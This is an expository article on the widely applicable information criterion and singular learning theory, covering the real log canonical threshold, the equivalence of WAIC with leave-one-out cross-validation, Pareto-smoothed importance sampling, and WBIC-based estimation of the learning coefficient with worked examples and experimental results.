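# The Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC) and singular learning theory

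## Singular models and the real log canonical threshold

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates how well a Bayesian statistical model will predict new data, using only the training data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced it as a generalization of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which dates from the 1970s and relies on assumptions that do not hold for neural networks, mixture models and many other widely used models. Watanabe's theory of such models is called singular learning theory. It uses algebraic geometry, and its central quantity is a positive number λ, the real log canonical threshold (also called the learning coefficient), which replaces half the number of parameters in the formulas of classical statistics. Researchers now also use a local version of λ to study how neural networks change during training.

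### The Bayesian set-up

Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from an unknown true distribution q(x). A statistician proposes a model p(x|w), which is a family of distributions indexed by a parameter w with d real components, and a prior φ(w) over w. For a neural network, w is the list of all the weights. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, treats the model and prior as a pair of candidates, either of which may be wrong, rather than as a statement of anyone's beliefs.

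The posterior is the distribution over parameters after seeing the data. It is proportional to

φ(w) · p(X₁|w)^β · … · p(Xₙ|w)^β

where the exponent β is the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. Larger values pile the posterior up on the best-fitting parameters, and β = ∞ formally corresponds to maximum likelihood, the method of keeping only the single parameter that fits best. (Below, β = 1 unless another value appears.)

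The Bayesian predictive distribution for a new x is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior. Its generalization loss Gₙ is the expected negative log probability it gives to a new draw from q. A single parameter w has expected loss L(w) and average training loss Lₙ(w), and w₀ is a parameter that minimizes L. The generalization error, Gₙ − L(w₀), is the predictive distribution's loss relative to the best single parameter. The excess loss of a parameter w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), which is zero at the best parameters and positive elsewhere.

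The other quantity of interest is the free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) · … · p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

The free energy Fₙ is the negative log of the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives the whole dataset after averaging over the prior. The marginal likelihood is also a product of one-step-ahead predictions, so the expected generalization loss Gₙ at n data points equals the expected rise in free energy when one more point is added. The model with the lowest Fₙ still may not have the lowest Gₙ, so statisticians use separate criteria for the two.

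### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the parameters, and it is positive definite when the likelihood responds to changes in every direction.

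A very small neural network shows the difference. Suppose the network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with Gaussian noise on the output, and the true function is zero. If either a or b is zero, the network outputs zero whatever the other parameter is. The best parameters therefore form two lines in the (a, b) plane, which cross at the origin, and no amount of data can distinguish between points on them. Moving along either line doesn't change the output, so the Fisher information matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every point on the lines, and both eigenvalues are zero at the origin.

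Bigger networks have more of this redundancy. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2018; first published in 2010) describes an experiment in which a network with three hidden units and 18 parameters learns from data generated by a one-unit network. Two of the three units are unnecessary. Their output weights can be zero while their input weights take any value, or they can duplicate the useful unit and share its output weight. The set of true parameters therefore has singularities, which are points (like the crossing above) where it stops being a smooth curve or surface.

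Singular models are common. Normal mixtures, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines and reduced rank regression are all singular, and Watanabe observes more generally that models built to extract hidden structure tend to be singular.

### Why AIC and BIC lose their justification

Both classical criteria add a penalty for the parameter count d to a measure of fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the free energy by

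nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

where ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate. The argument behind it is that in a regular model the loss near its minimum looks like a quadratic bowl, so the posterior looks like a Gaussian whose width shrinks as 1/√n in each of d directions. Its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), and minus the log of that is (d/2) log n.

AIC estimates loss on new data. In Watanabe's scaling, it is the training loss at ŵ plus d/n, which textbooks multiply by 2n. Fitting d parameters to noise lowers the training loss by d/(2n) on average and raises the loss on new data by the same amount, so adding d/n corrects for the average difference between the two losses.

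In a singular model, the loss is flat along a line of equally good parameters and stays flat as n grows, so the posterior cannot be approximated by a Gaussian and the determinant in the BIC calculation is zero. Maximum likelihood also selects, from a continuum of equally good parameters, the one that best matches the noise. Watanabe's 2022 review derives the resulting excess loss as the maximum of a random process over the set of optimal parameters, whose average need not equal d. As a result, AIC does not equal the average generalization error and BIC does not equal the free energy, even in the limit of infinite data.

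### λ as a volume exponent

What replaces d is a measure of how much room there is near the optimum. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the parameters whose excess loss K(w) is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many parameters are nearly optimal. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give a reading in terms of information: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε costs λ further bits to specify the set of good parameters.

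Three cases with two parameters, u and v, each running from −1 to 1 under a uniform prior, show what the law measures.

For K = u² + v², the parameters with K < ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, where λ = d/2.

For K = (u + v)², the points where K < ε form a diagonal strip of area about 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Such a K arises when the model depends on u and v only through their sum. The model then effectively has one parameter, and a statistician could rewrite it in terms of s = u + v and use BIC with d = 1.

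K = u²v² cannot be rewritten this way. Up to a constant, it is the excess loss of the tanh network above near the origin, with u = a and v = b. The region where |uv| < √ε is a cross with arms that thin out towards the edges, and its area is 2√ε·log(1/ε) + 4√ε. Hence λ = 1/2 again, but m = 2 because of the logarithm. The matrix of second derivatives has rank zero at the origin, so counting the directions in which the loss curves would wrongly imply that the model has no complexity.

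At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square, the strip about 1%, and the cross about 5.6%.

Watanabe's reviews list rules that save some of this work. If K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, its λ is the sum of their λ's, and if K is a product of such functions, its λ is the smallest of theirs. Since u² alone has λ = 1/2, the sum u² + v² has λ = 1 and the product u²v² has λ = 1/2.

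### The zeta function and resolution of singularities

There is an equivalent definition, which is the one most of the proofs use. Consider the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

for a complex number z. The integral makes sense when the real part of z is positive, and the function extends from there to the whole complex plane apart from isolated poles, points where it blows up. Its largest pole lies at −λ, and the order of that pole is m. For K = u²v² on the unit square the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at z = −1/2, which agrees with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

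That calculation was easy because K was already a product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, from 1964, guarantees that any analytic K can be brought into this form. There is a change of variables w = g(u), put together from finitely many coordinate patches, after which

K = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

in each patch, while the prior times the Jacobian (the factor by which g stretches volume) is a positive function times |u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d|. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain it. It follows that λ is a rational number. It also does not depend on which change of variables one picks.

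Watanabe's 2012 paper works through a network example with three parameters and

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

A loss of this kind arises, for instance, when a network a·s(bx) + cx with s(t) = t + t² learns the zero function. The decisive patch keeps a and b and replaces c by a new variable t through c = ab(bt − 1). Substituting gives ab + c = ab²t, so

K = a²b⁴(t² + 1)

with Jacobian |ab²|. The coordinate a contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the coordinate b contributes (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. None of the other patches goes lower, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1, against d/2 = 3/2. The addition rule offers a quick check. At an optimal point with b = c = 0 but a ≠ 0, K behaves like s² + b⁴ with s = ab + c, and 1/2 + 1/4 is again 3/4.

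Resolution is needed to handle the randomness of the data as well as to find the volume. Dividing the noise in the training loss by √K gives 0/0 at the optimal parameters, which are the ones that matter. In the new coordinates this ratio is well defined, and it converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process.

Even with Hironaka's theorem, λ is hard to find. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) call explicit resolution "notoriously difficult". Their paper, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, gives the first algorithm guaranteed to return the exact local λ for any polynomial K in two variables. For models with more than two parameters, exact values come from separate mathematical work on each family, such as mixtures, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks.

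The mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, traces the zeta function to Israel Gel'fand, and algebraic geometers knew the complex form of the threshold well. In 1985, John Hartigan pointed out that standard likelihood theory fails for normal mixtures. Watanabe connected the mathematics to this statistical problem in papers from 1999 and 2001, which derived the average free energy of singular models whose family contains the true distribution. The 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* set out the full theory, and further work in 2010 extended it to many cases where the true distribution lies outside the model.

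### What λ controls

Two results carry most of the later theory. The expected generalization loss is

E[Gₙ] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n, and the free energy is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

A rough argument shows where the free energy expansion comes from. Apart from the term nLₙ(w₀), the free energy is minus the log of an integral of roughly e^(−nK(w)) against the prior. The integrand is close to 1 where K is below 1/n and negligible where K is much larger, so the integral is about V(1/n). By the volume law, this is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the log gives the expansion. The expansion is consistent with the expected generalization error of about λ/n, since one more data point raises λ log n by about that amount.

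In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1 if the prior is positive at w₀. The free energy then has BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n, and the generalization error is d/(2n), as in the classical theory behind AIC. At a singular optimum where the prior is positive, λ is less than d/2. But Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, vanishes at singularities, which makes λ at least d/2.

How much smaller λ can be is clearest for the tanh network with H hidden units learning the zero function. For one input and one output, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact value

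λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

where k is the whole-number part of √H. One unit gives 1/2, as in the worked example. A hundred units give λ = 5, where d/2 would be 100. The paper then compares training all the weights with freezing the input weights at random values, which makes the model regular. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the frozen network has a generalization error of about 500,000/n, and the fully trained one at most about 13,737/n, despite having twice as many weights to fit. A zero target makes every hidden unit redundant, so this is a flattering case for singular models, and both figures assume that n is far larger than H. Still, the comparison runs against the intuition that more trained parameters must mean more overfitting.

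These gains apply to Bayesian prediction, which averages over the flat region. Maximum likelihood tends to do worse than Bayesian prediction on the same singular models.

The proofs also require a bounded parameter space and a log likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. Tanh networks satisfy the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks in general do not, because the activation has a kink. A further condition, relatively finite variance, is that the log likelihood ratio between w₀ and a nearby w does not fluctuate too much compared with its mean K(w). This holds whenever the true distribution lies in the model or is regular for it. When the true distribution is outside a singular model, as is presumably usual for a neural network on real data, the condition holds only in some cases, and the expansions can change where it fails. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning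 Theory* (2026) also criticizes the theory as "inherently asymptotic" and aims to develop a version for finite n.

*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) stresses that λ depends on the true distribution q as well as on the model and the prior. The same one-unit tanh network has λ = 1/2 when the truth is zero and λ = 1 when the truth is a nonzero tanh curve. Since q is unknown in practice, λ cannot simply replace d/2, and a usable criterion has to estimate Gₙ without knowing λ.

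## How WAIC estimates generalization loss

WAIC avoids the need to know λ by measuring its correction from the posterior. The formula is

WAIC = T + βV/n

The first term, T, is the training loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution,

T = −(1/n) Σᵢ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)]

where E_w is the average over the posterior. On average, T is lower than the generalization loss, because the data points that score the prediction also shaped the posterior. The second term corrects for this through V, the functional variance:

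V = Σᵢ Var_w[log p(Xᵢ|w)]

Here Var_w is the variance over the posterior. If a data point has nearly the same log likelihood under every plausible parameter, deleting it would leave the posterior almost unchanged, so its training loss is a fair estimate of the loss if the point were left out. If its log likelihood varies a lot, the point has shifted the posterior towards parameters that fit it, so its training loss is too low. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) therefore uses each observation's contribution to the penalty to identify influential observations.

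In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V averages about d when n is large and β = 1, so the penalty V/n averages about d/n, which is AIC's penalty. In a singular model, the average of V can differ from d. The singular fluctuation, ν, is the limit of half the average of βV as n grows. At β = 1, the training error, T − Lₙ(w₀), averages about (λ − 2ν)/n. Adding V/n, which averages about 2ν/n, gives about λ/n, the expected generalization error. The correction therefore doesn't require knowing λ or ν.

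### Computing it from posterior draws

At β = 1 the calculation takes five steps.

1. Draw S parameter settings from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).
2. Compute the likelihood of every data point under every draw.
3. For each data point, average the likelihoods over the draws and take minus the log. The mean of these values over the data is T.
4. For each data point, take the variance of the log likelihoods over the draws. The sum of these variances is V.
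5. Add V/n to T.

Suppose there are two observations (n = 2) and two equally weighted draws. The first observation has likelihoods 0.5 and 0.3 under the two draws, and the second has 0.2 and 0.4. The average likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.3, so T = −(log 0.4 + log 0.3)/2 = 1.060. The variances of the log likelihoods are 0.065 and 0.120, so V = 0.185 and WAIC = T + V/2 = 1.060 + 0.093 = 1.153. The leave-one-out loss from the same draws is 1.151, using a formula given below. These invented numbers illustrate the arithmetic but do not test the theorem, which concerns large n.

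Published WAIC values come on several scales. Many statistics packages multiply by 2n, which turns 1.153 into 4.611. Others multiply by −n to estimate the total log probability of n new data points, which gives −2.306, and on this scale higher is better. Software may also divide by S − 1 instead of S when computing the variance. With two draws, this doubles V and raises WAIC to 1.245, but with thousands of draws the difference is negligible.

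A second version of the penalty replaces each variance with twice the gap between the log of the average likelihood and the average log likelihood. When the variance is small, this gap is about half the variance, so the two versions give similar penalties. In the toy case, the total is 0.182 instead of 0.185. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) describes both versions, and *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) uses the second.

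### Why it matches leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one data point, and scores the prediction for the missing point. The expected leave-one-out loss equals the expected generalization loss with n − 1 data points, but fitting the model n times takes a lot of computation. Watanabe proved in 2010 that WAIC and the leave-one-out loss are close on each dataset as well as on average.

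The proof starts by rewriting the leave-one-out loss in terms of the full posterior. The posterior contains one likelihood factor per data point, so removing Xᵢ amounts to dividing each parameter's weight by p(Xᵢ|w). At β = 1, the probability that the other data give to Xᵢ is therefore

1 / E_w[1/p(Xᵢ|w)]

which is the harmonic mean of its likelihoods. In the toy case this gives 0.375 and 0.267, where the training loss used 0.4 and 0.3.

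Now define a single function of a real number α,

F(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)^α]

The leave-one-out loss C is F(−1), the training loss T is −F(1), and V/n is the second derivative F″(0). Expanding F around zero gives

C = −Y₁ + Y₂/2 − Y₃/6 + Y₄/24 − …

WAIC = −Y₁ + Y₂/2 − Y₃/6 − Y₄/24 − …

where Yₖ is the k-th derivative of F at zero. These are cumulants: Y₁ is the posterior mean of the log likelihood, averaged over the data, Y₂ is its variance, and the later ones describe the shape of its distribution. The two expansions first differ at the fourth term, by Y₄/12. (In the toy case Y₄/12 is −0.0016 and the actual difference is −0.0015.)

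The steps so far are algebra, but singular learning theory is needed to show that Yₖ shrinks like n^(−k/2) even when the posterior never concentrates on one point. The difference between C and WAIC is then of order 1/n², while the generalization error they estimate is of order 1/n. The third term cancels only at β = 1, and at other temperatures the difference is of order n^(−3/2). For regular models at β = 1, *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design* (Watanabe, 2015) gives a difference of order 1/n³.

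### The inverse correlation with the true error

A less welcome theorem from the 2010 paper concerns individual datasets. At β = 1,

(Gₙ − L(w₀)) + (C − Lₙ(w₀)) = 2λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n

and the same holds with WAIC in place of C. Both brackets on the left vary from dataset to dataset, but 2λ/n is a constant. Each bracket averages λ/n, so WAIC is right on average. But when the true generalization error on a particular dataset is above λ/n, the error that WAIC reports is below it by about the same amount.

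Watanabe (2022) writes in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* that this still lacks an intuitive explanation. However, the formulas for regular models suggest one. In these models, fitting noise lowers the training loss by as much as it raises the loss on new data, to leading order. This balance, which underlies AIC, holds on each dataset and not only on average.

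Suppose, then, that two models both contain the truth and have the same λ. If their WAIC values differ by an amount of order 1/n, the model with the lower WAIC has the higher generalization loss on that dataset. WAIC is much more reliable for choosing between models when one can represent the truth better than the other, because that difference does not shrink as n grows.

The 2010 experiment illustrates both theorems with the 18-parameter tanh network from the previous section, which has two more hidden units than it needs. Watanabe drew 100 datasets with n = 200 and approximated each posterior with 2,000 samples from ten MCMC runs. The results below are errors, which are losses minus the loss of the best parameter.

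| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 | 1 |
| Training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 | −0.854 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.0298 | 0.0137 | −0.854 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 | −0.873 |
| DIC, first version | −35.1 | 19.1 | 0.031 |
| DIC, second version | 0.0415 | 0.0235 | −0.327 |

WAIC and cross-validation had a correlation of 0.996. Both had means slightly above the mean true generalization error, but 100 datasets are too few to tell whether these differences are due to chance. The sum of generalization error and cross-validation error averaged 0.0562, which corresponds to λ ≈ 5.6, compared with d/2 = 9. If the theorem held exactly at n = 200, this sum would be the same for every dataset. Its standard deviation was 0.0071, smaller than that of either error but far from zero. The estimate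 of ν was 7.9, so V averaged about 15.8, while the corresponding term in AIC is 18.

The deviance information criterion (DIC) does badly here. Its first version measures complexity by comparing the average log likelihood over the posterior with the log likelihood at the average parameter. In a singular model, the average parameter can fit the data badly. For example, a hidden unit computes the same function if both its input and output weights change sign. If the posterior covers both versions equally, the average weights are zero, and a network with those weights outputs zero. The penalty then becomes large and negative. The second version uses the posterior variance of the total log likelihood, instead of the variance for each data point separately, and it overestimated the true error by more than half.

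Watanabe's 2022 paper allows a rough estimate of how much the inverse correlation reduces WAIC's accuracy on a single dataset. The model was a product of an 8×6 and a 6×8 matrix, fitted to 200 noisy observations of an 8×8 matrix of rank 2, and the experiment was repeated 200 times. The generalization error averaged 0.117, WAIC and leave-one-out both averaged 0.118, and AIC averaged 0.150. But the root-mean-square gap between WAIC and the true error on the same dataset was 0.049, about twice the true error's own standard deviation of 0.025. A constant estimate of λ/n = 0.12 would have been closer to the true error, but it requires knowing λ.

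Watanabe proposes an adjusted cross-validation to reduce this problem. It computes the leave-one-out loss on one half of the data, tests predictions from that half on the other half, and averages the two losses. In the matrix experiment, the gap fell to 0.039. The proof that the adjustment reduces the variance covers only regular models.

The original criteria seem better for choosing a prior. In a regular model, the prior that minimizes WAIC or the leave-one-out loss converges to the one that minimizes the average generalization loss, but not to the one that minimizes the loss on the dataset at hand. In a polynomial regression with 20 data points, the prior setting chosen with WAIC differed from the optimum by 0.81 (root mean square), compared with 0.85 for leave-one-out, 1.22 for the adjusted version and 1.75 for the free energy.

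### Where the equivalence can fail

The proofs assume independent data. With dependent data, WAIC and leave-one-out need not agree, and either may estimate the loss for the wrong prediction task. Aki Vehtari (2018), in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, argues that validity depends on which observations are exchangeable and on the prediction task. For a time series, leave-one-out may be suitable for filling a gap but misleading for forecasting. Transforming the data sometimes helps. *Bayesian Model Selection with an Application to Cosmology* (2025) removes the correlations between observations before computing WAIC.

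The draws also have to represent the posterior. If they don't, WAIC, exact leave-one-out and the harmonic-mean shortcut can give three different values. If a chain explores only part of the flat region of a singular model, the estimated variance will tend to be too small, which makes the penalty too small.

The hardest condition to check is relatively finite variance, which can fail when a singular model cannot represent the true distribution. The theorems therefore do not automatically cover neural networks trained on real data. Watanabe also assumes that all optimal parameters give the same distribution. This assumption fails if two different distributions in the model are equally good best approximations to the true one.

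### Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out

In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) accept the asymptotic theory but recommend computing leave-one-out cross-validation directly. The harmonic-mean formula does this from a single set of posterior draws by giving each draw the weight 1/p(Xᵢ|w). But these weights can have infinite variance, and a few draws under which Xᵢ is very unlikely can dominate the average.

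Their remedy, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest 20% of the weights for each data point. It then replaces those weights with their expected values under the fitted distribution and caps any that remain extreme. A high value of the fitted shape parameter k̂ indicates that the result may be unreliable. When k̂ is below 0.5, the raw weights have finite variance, and Vehtari and colleagues found that PSIS performs well up to about 0.7. Above that, they advise refitting the model without that data point, using cross-validation with larger held-out groups, or choosing a more robust model.

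WAIC has no diagnostic with comparable theory behind it. Vehtari and colleagues suggest, based on simulations, not trusting WAIC when any single data point's variance term exceeds 0.4. They use the expansions above to explain the problem. WAIC matches leave-one-out cross-validation in the first three terms, but all its later terms are those of the training loss, so WAIC is biased towards the training fit when those later terms are not negligible.

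Their main example uses estimates of the effect of a test-preparation programme in eight schools, with a hierarchical model that pulls the eight effects towards a common mean. They multiplied the estimates by factors from 0.1 to 4 and kept the standard errors fixed. Below a factor of about 1.5, all the methods roughly agreed. At larger factors, the model shares little information between schools, so leaving one out removes nearly all the information about its effect, and the full posterior poorly approximates the leave-one-out posterior. All the approximations eventually failed, though PSIS performed best.

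In a comment on the group's 2016 blog post, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation in Stan and rstanarm using leave-one-out cross-validation*, a reader, apparently Watanabe, objected that WAIC estimates the generalization error and is "not an approximating tool" for cross-validation, so a fair test would measure how far each method is from the generalization error. The commenter added that a simple experiment shows a case where WAIC is closer than PSIS.

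The objection is correct about the target, and a simulation in the 2015 paper partly supports it. Vehtari and colleagues generated artificial schools and scored each method on independent test data. WAIC had slightly lower error than every other method, including exact leave-one-out, as long as the true effects varied little between schools. As the variation grew, WAIC's bias grew faster than that of PSIS. Both methods use the same draws and take little computation, so the k̂ warning is a good practical reason to prefer PSIS. The manual for the group's software still recommends PSIS over WAIC.

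### Tests on neural networks

There is less evidence on larger neural networks. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studies how the choice of architecture and posterior approximation affects Bayesian neural networks, and computes WAIC and PSIS from the posterior draws. For the network fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based MCMC method, the PSIS leave-one-out estimate was informative about performance on unfamiliar data, but a check of the model's simulated data was not. The paper repeats the warning about using WAIC with small samples and weak priors, and advises checking that WAIC and PSIS agree. Comparing them can reveal a failure of WAIC's expansion, but is much less likely to reveal a bad posterior approximation, because both estimates come from the same draws and can be wrong together.

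Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, included WAIC in a benchmark of measures that might predict how well image classifiers generalize. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied settings such as the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. They tested whether each measure, computed from the original data alone, ranked the networks by how much accuracy they lost on corrupted or perturbed images. The best single measures were mostly based on sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights move) or on gradients with respect to the input. Information criteria, including AIC and WAIC, were useful in some conditions but not others.

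This benchmark is a hard and indirect test of WAIC. The theorems concern log loss on new data from the same distribution, whereas the benchmark's main targets are accuracy gaps on altered images. Each training run also produces a single set of weights, so the WAIC value depends on how one builds a distribution over weights from them, and the proofs apply only if that distribution is the actual posterior.

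## Estimating the threshold with WBIC and the local learning coefficient

WAIC estimates a model's loss on new data but does not give the value of λ. On average, WAIC exceeds Lₙ(w₀), the training loss of the best parameter, by λ/n, but w₀ is unknown, so λ cannot be computed from this difference. WAIC also does not estimate the free energy, which is used to compare how well models account for the whole dataset. Sampling from the posterior at a lower inverse temperature makes both λ and the free energy easier to estimate.

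### WBIC: free energy from one temperature

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average total training loss over the posterior at a particular temperature:

WBIC = E_w^β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n

For 500 data points β is 0.16, so each point has about a sixth of its usual weight.

To see why this estimates the free energy, let Fₙ(β) be the free energy with the likelihood raised to the power β. It is zero at β = 0, where only the prior is left, and it equals the ordinary free energy Fₙ at β = 1. Its derivative is the average of nLₙ(w) over the posterior at that β, so

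Fₙ = ∫₀¹ E_w^β[nLₙ(w)] dβ

Estimating the integral by sampling at many temperatures and adding up the results takes a lot of computation. The interval has length one, so the integral equals the mean height of the curve. The curve falls steadily as β rises because the posterior moves towards better-fitting parameters. It therefore reaches its mean height at exactly one value, β*.

The volume law shows roughly where β* lies. When m = 1, the prior density of the excess loss K near a small value t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by about e^(−nβt), which makes nβK follow a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both λ. The average of nK is then λ/β, and

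E_w^β[nLₙ(w)] ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β

To leading order, the free energy is nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, and the mean of nLₙ(w) under the posterior at inverse temperature β is nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. These expressions match at β = 1/log n, whatever λ is.

This argument leaves out the noise in the training loss. Watanabe proved that the relative effect of the noise shrinks like √β, which leaves a random error of order √(log n) in WBIC. That error has mean zero and grows more slowly than λ log n. It disappears in some models, including regular ones, where WBIC agrees with BIC in the limit.

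WBIC also has a smaller, systematic error. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, showed that WBIC is on average below nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n by the singular fluctuation ν at β = 1/log n. The title refers to overestimation because Imai works with the log marginal likelihood, which is minus the free energy. Imai proposes adding βV/2 to WBIC, computed from the same draws.

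Imai tried the correction on two regression models of the strength of 42 pine specimens, whose exact free energies are 310.13 and 301.70. WBIC gave 308.09 and 299.33, and the corrected version came closer on both, with 310.10 and 300.83. But comparing the models depends on the difference between their free energies, which was 8.42 exactly, 8.77 with WBIC and 9.27 with the correction. WBIC's errors had mostly cancelled, so correcting them made the estimated difference slightly less accurate. Both versions still ranked the models correctly.

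### Estimating λ from the same draws

The approximation above contains two unknowns, nLₙ(w₀) and λ. Taking averages at two inverse temperatures, both of order 1/log n, removes the first:

λ ≈ (E_w^β₁[nLₙ(w)] − E_w^β₂[nLₙ(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

Watanabe tested WBIC and this estimate on a reduced rank regression model that predicts six outputs from six inputs through a product of two matrices, BA. The inner dimension H limits the rank of the product. The true rank was 3, and each of 100 datasets had 500 points. For each H from 1 to 6, a Metropolis sampler (a basic form of MCMC) discarded its first 50,000 steps, then kept 2,000 draws, one every 100 steps. The two inverse temperatures were 1/log n and 1.5/log n, and Watanabe computed the average at the second by reweighting the draws made at the first.

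| Rank H | d/2 | Theoretical λ | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation | Mean WBIC relative to rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 | 17,828.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 | 3,017.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 | 16.6 |

WBIC chose rank 3 on all 100 datasets. Ranks 1 and 2 fit so badly that any sensible criterion would reject them, so the informative comparison is with rank 4. WBIC favored rank 3 over rank 4 by an average of 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.8, whereas BIC's penalty would rise by 37 between those ranks. A smaller penalty allows larger models when prediction is the aim, but Watanabe notes that it also makes the criterion less reliable at identifying the true model.

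The estimates of λ are close to the theoretical values but slightly low for ranks above 3. With 100 datasets, these shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. Watanabe attributes the differences to terms that grow more slowly than log n, including a log log n term at ranks 4 and 6, where m = 2.

The gamma distribution suggests another estimate, since its variance is also λ. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed

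λ ≈ β² Var_w^β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n

and proved that it converges to λ. This needs only one temperature. The same formula at β = 1 does not converge to λ in general, because an extra term involving the singular fluctuation remains, so the draws used for WAIC will not do.

Imai tested the variance-based estimate of λ on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, where λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimate averaged 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 at both sizes. Sampling separately at two temperatures, with β₂ twice β₁, gave 0.863 and 0.777 at the same sample sizes.

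The reweighting shortcut did much worse in Imai's test, averaging about 1.5 when the two temperatures were closest. This is odd because, when the gap between temperatures is small, the shortcut is algebraically almost the same as the variance estimate on the same draws. The result may therefore be due more to how Imai ran the calculation than to a flaw in reweighting.

Both estimates converge slowly. Their error is of order 1/√(log n) in general, so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. Averaging over many simulated datasets reduces the random part of the error much faster, but this requires a known distribution to simulate from.

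### The equation linking WAIC and WBIC

Computing both criteria normally takes two sets of posterior draws, one at β = 1 and one at β = 1/log n. Hayashi and colleagues derived an equation that connects them:

n E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + o(1)

Here E is the average over datasets and ν(1/log n) is the singular fluctuation at WBIC's temperature. The formula comes from subtracting the average of n times WAIC, nL(w₀) + λ, from the average of WBIC, nL(w₀) + λ log n − ν(1/log n).

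For practical use, Hayashi and colleagues replace λ with Imai's variance estimate and ν with βV/2, both computed at β = 1/log n. One set of draws then gives both WBIC and an approximation to WAIC, which could halve the amount of sampling needed.

The practical form is weakened by the factor log n − 1, which multiplies an error of order 1/√(log n) in the estimate of λ. Its stated error is therefore of order √(log n) before division by n. When two models have the same best loss, n times WAIC separates them only by the difference between their λ's. This difference is constant, so the error bound eventually exceeds it as n grows.

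In Watanabe's regression experiment, the estimated λ at rank 3 had a standard deviation of 0.47. Since log 500 − 1 is 5.2, a typical error in λ moves the result by about 2.5. The λ's of the rank 3 and rank 4 models differ by only 1.5. These figures come from the two-temperature estimate, and errors in WBIC might offset some of the effect. Part of the error averages out over datasets, but an analyst usually has only one dataset.

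The approximation should still separate models whose best losses differ. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that computing WAIC directly is more accurate, and they leave numerical tests to future work. For now the equation is more useful for understanding the two criteria than for replacing one of them.

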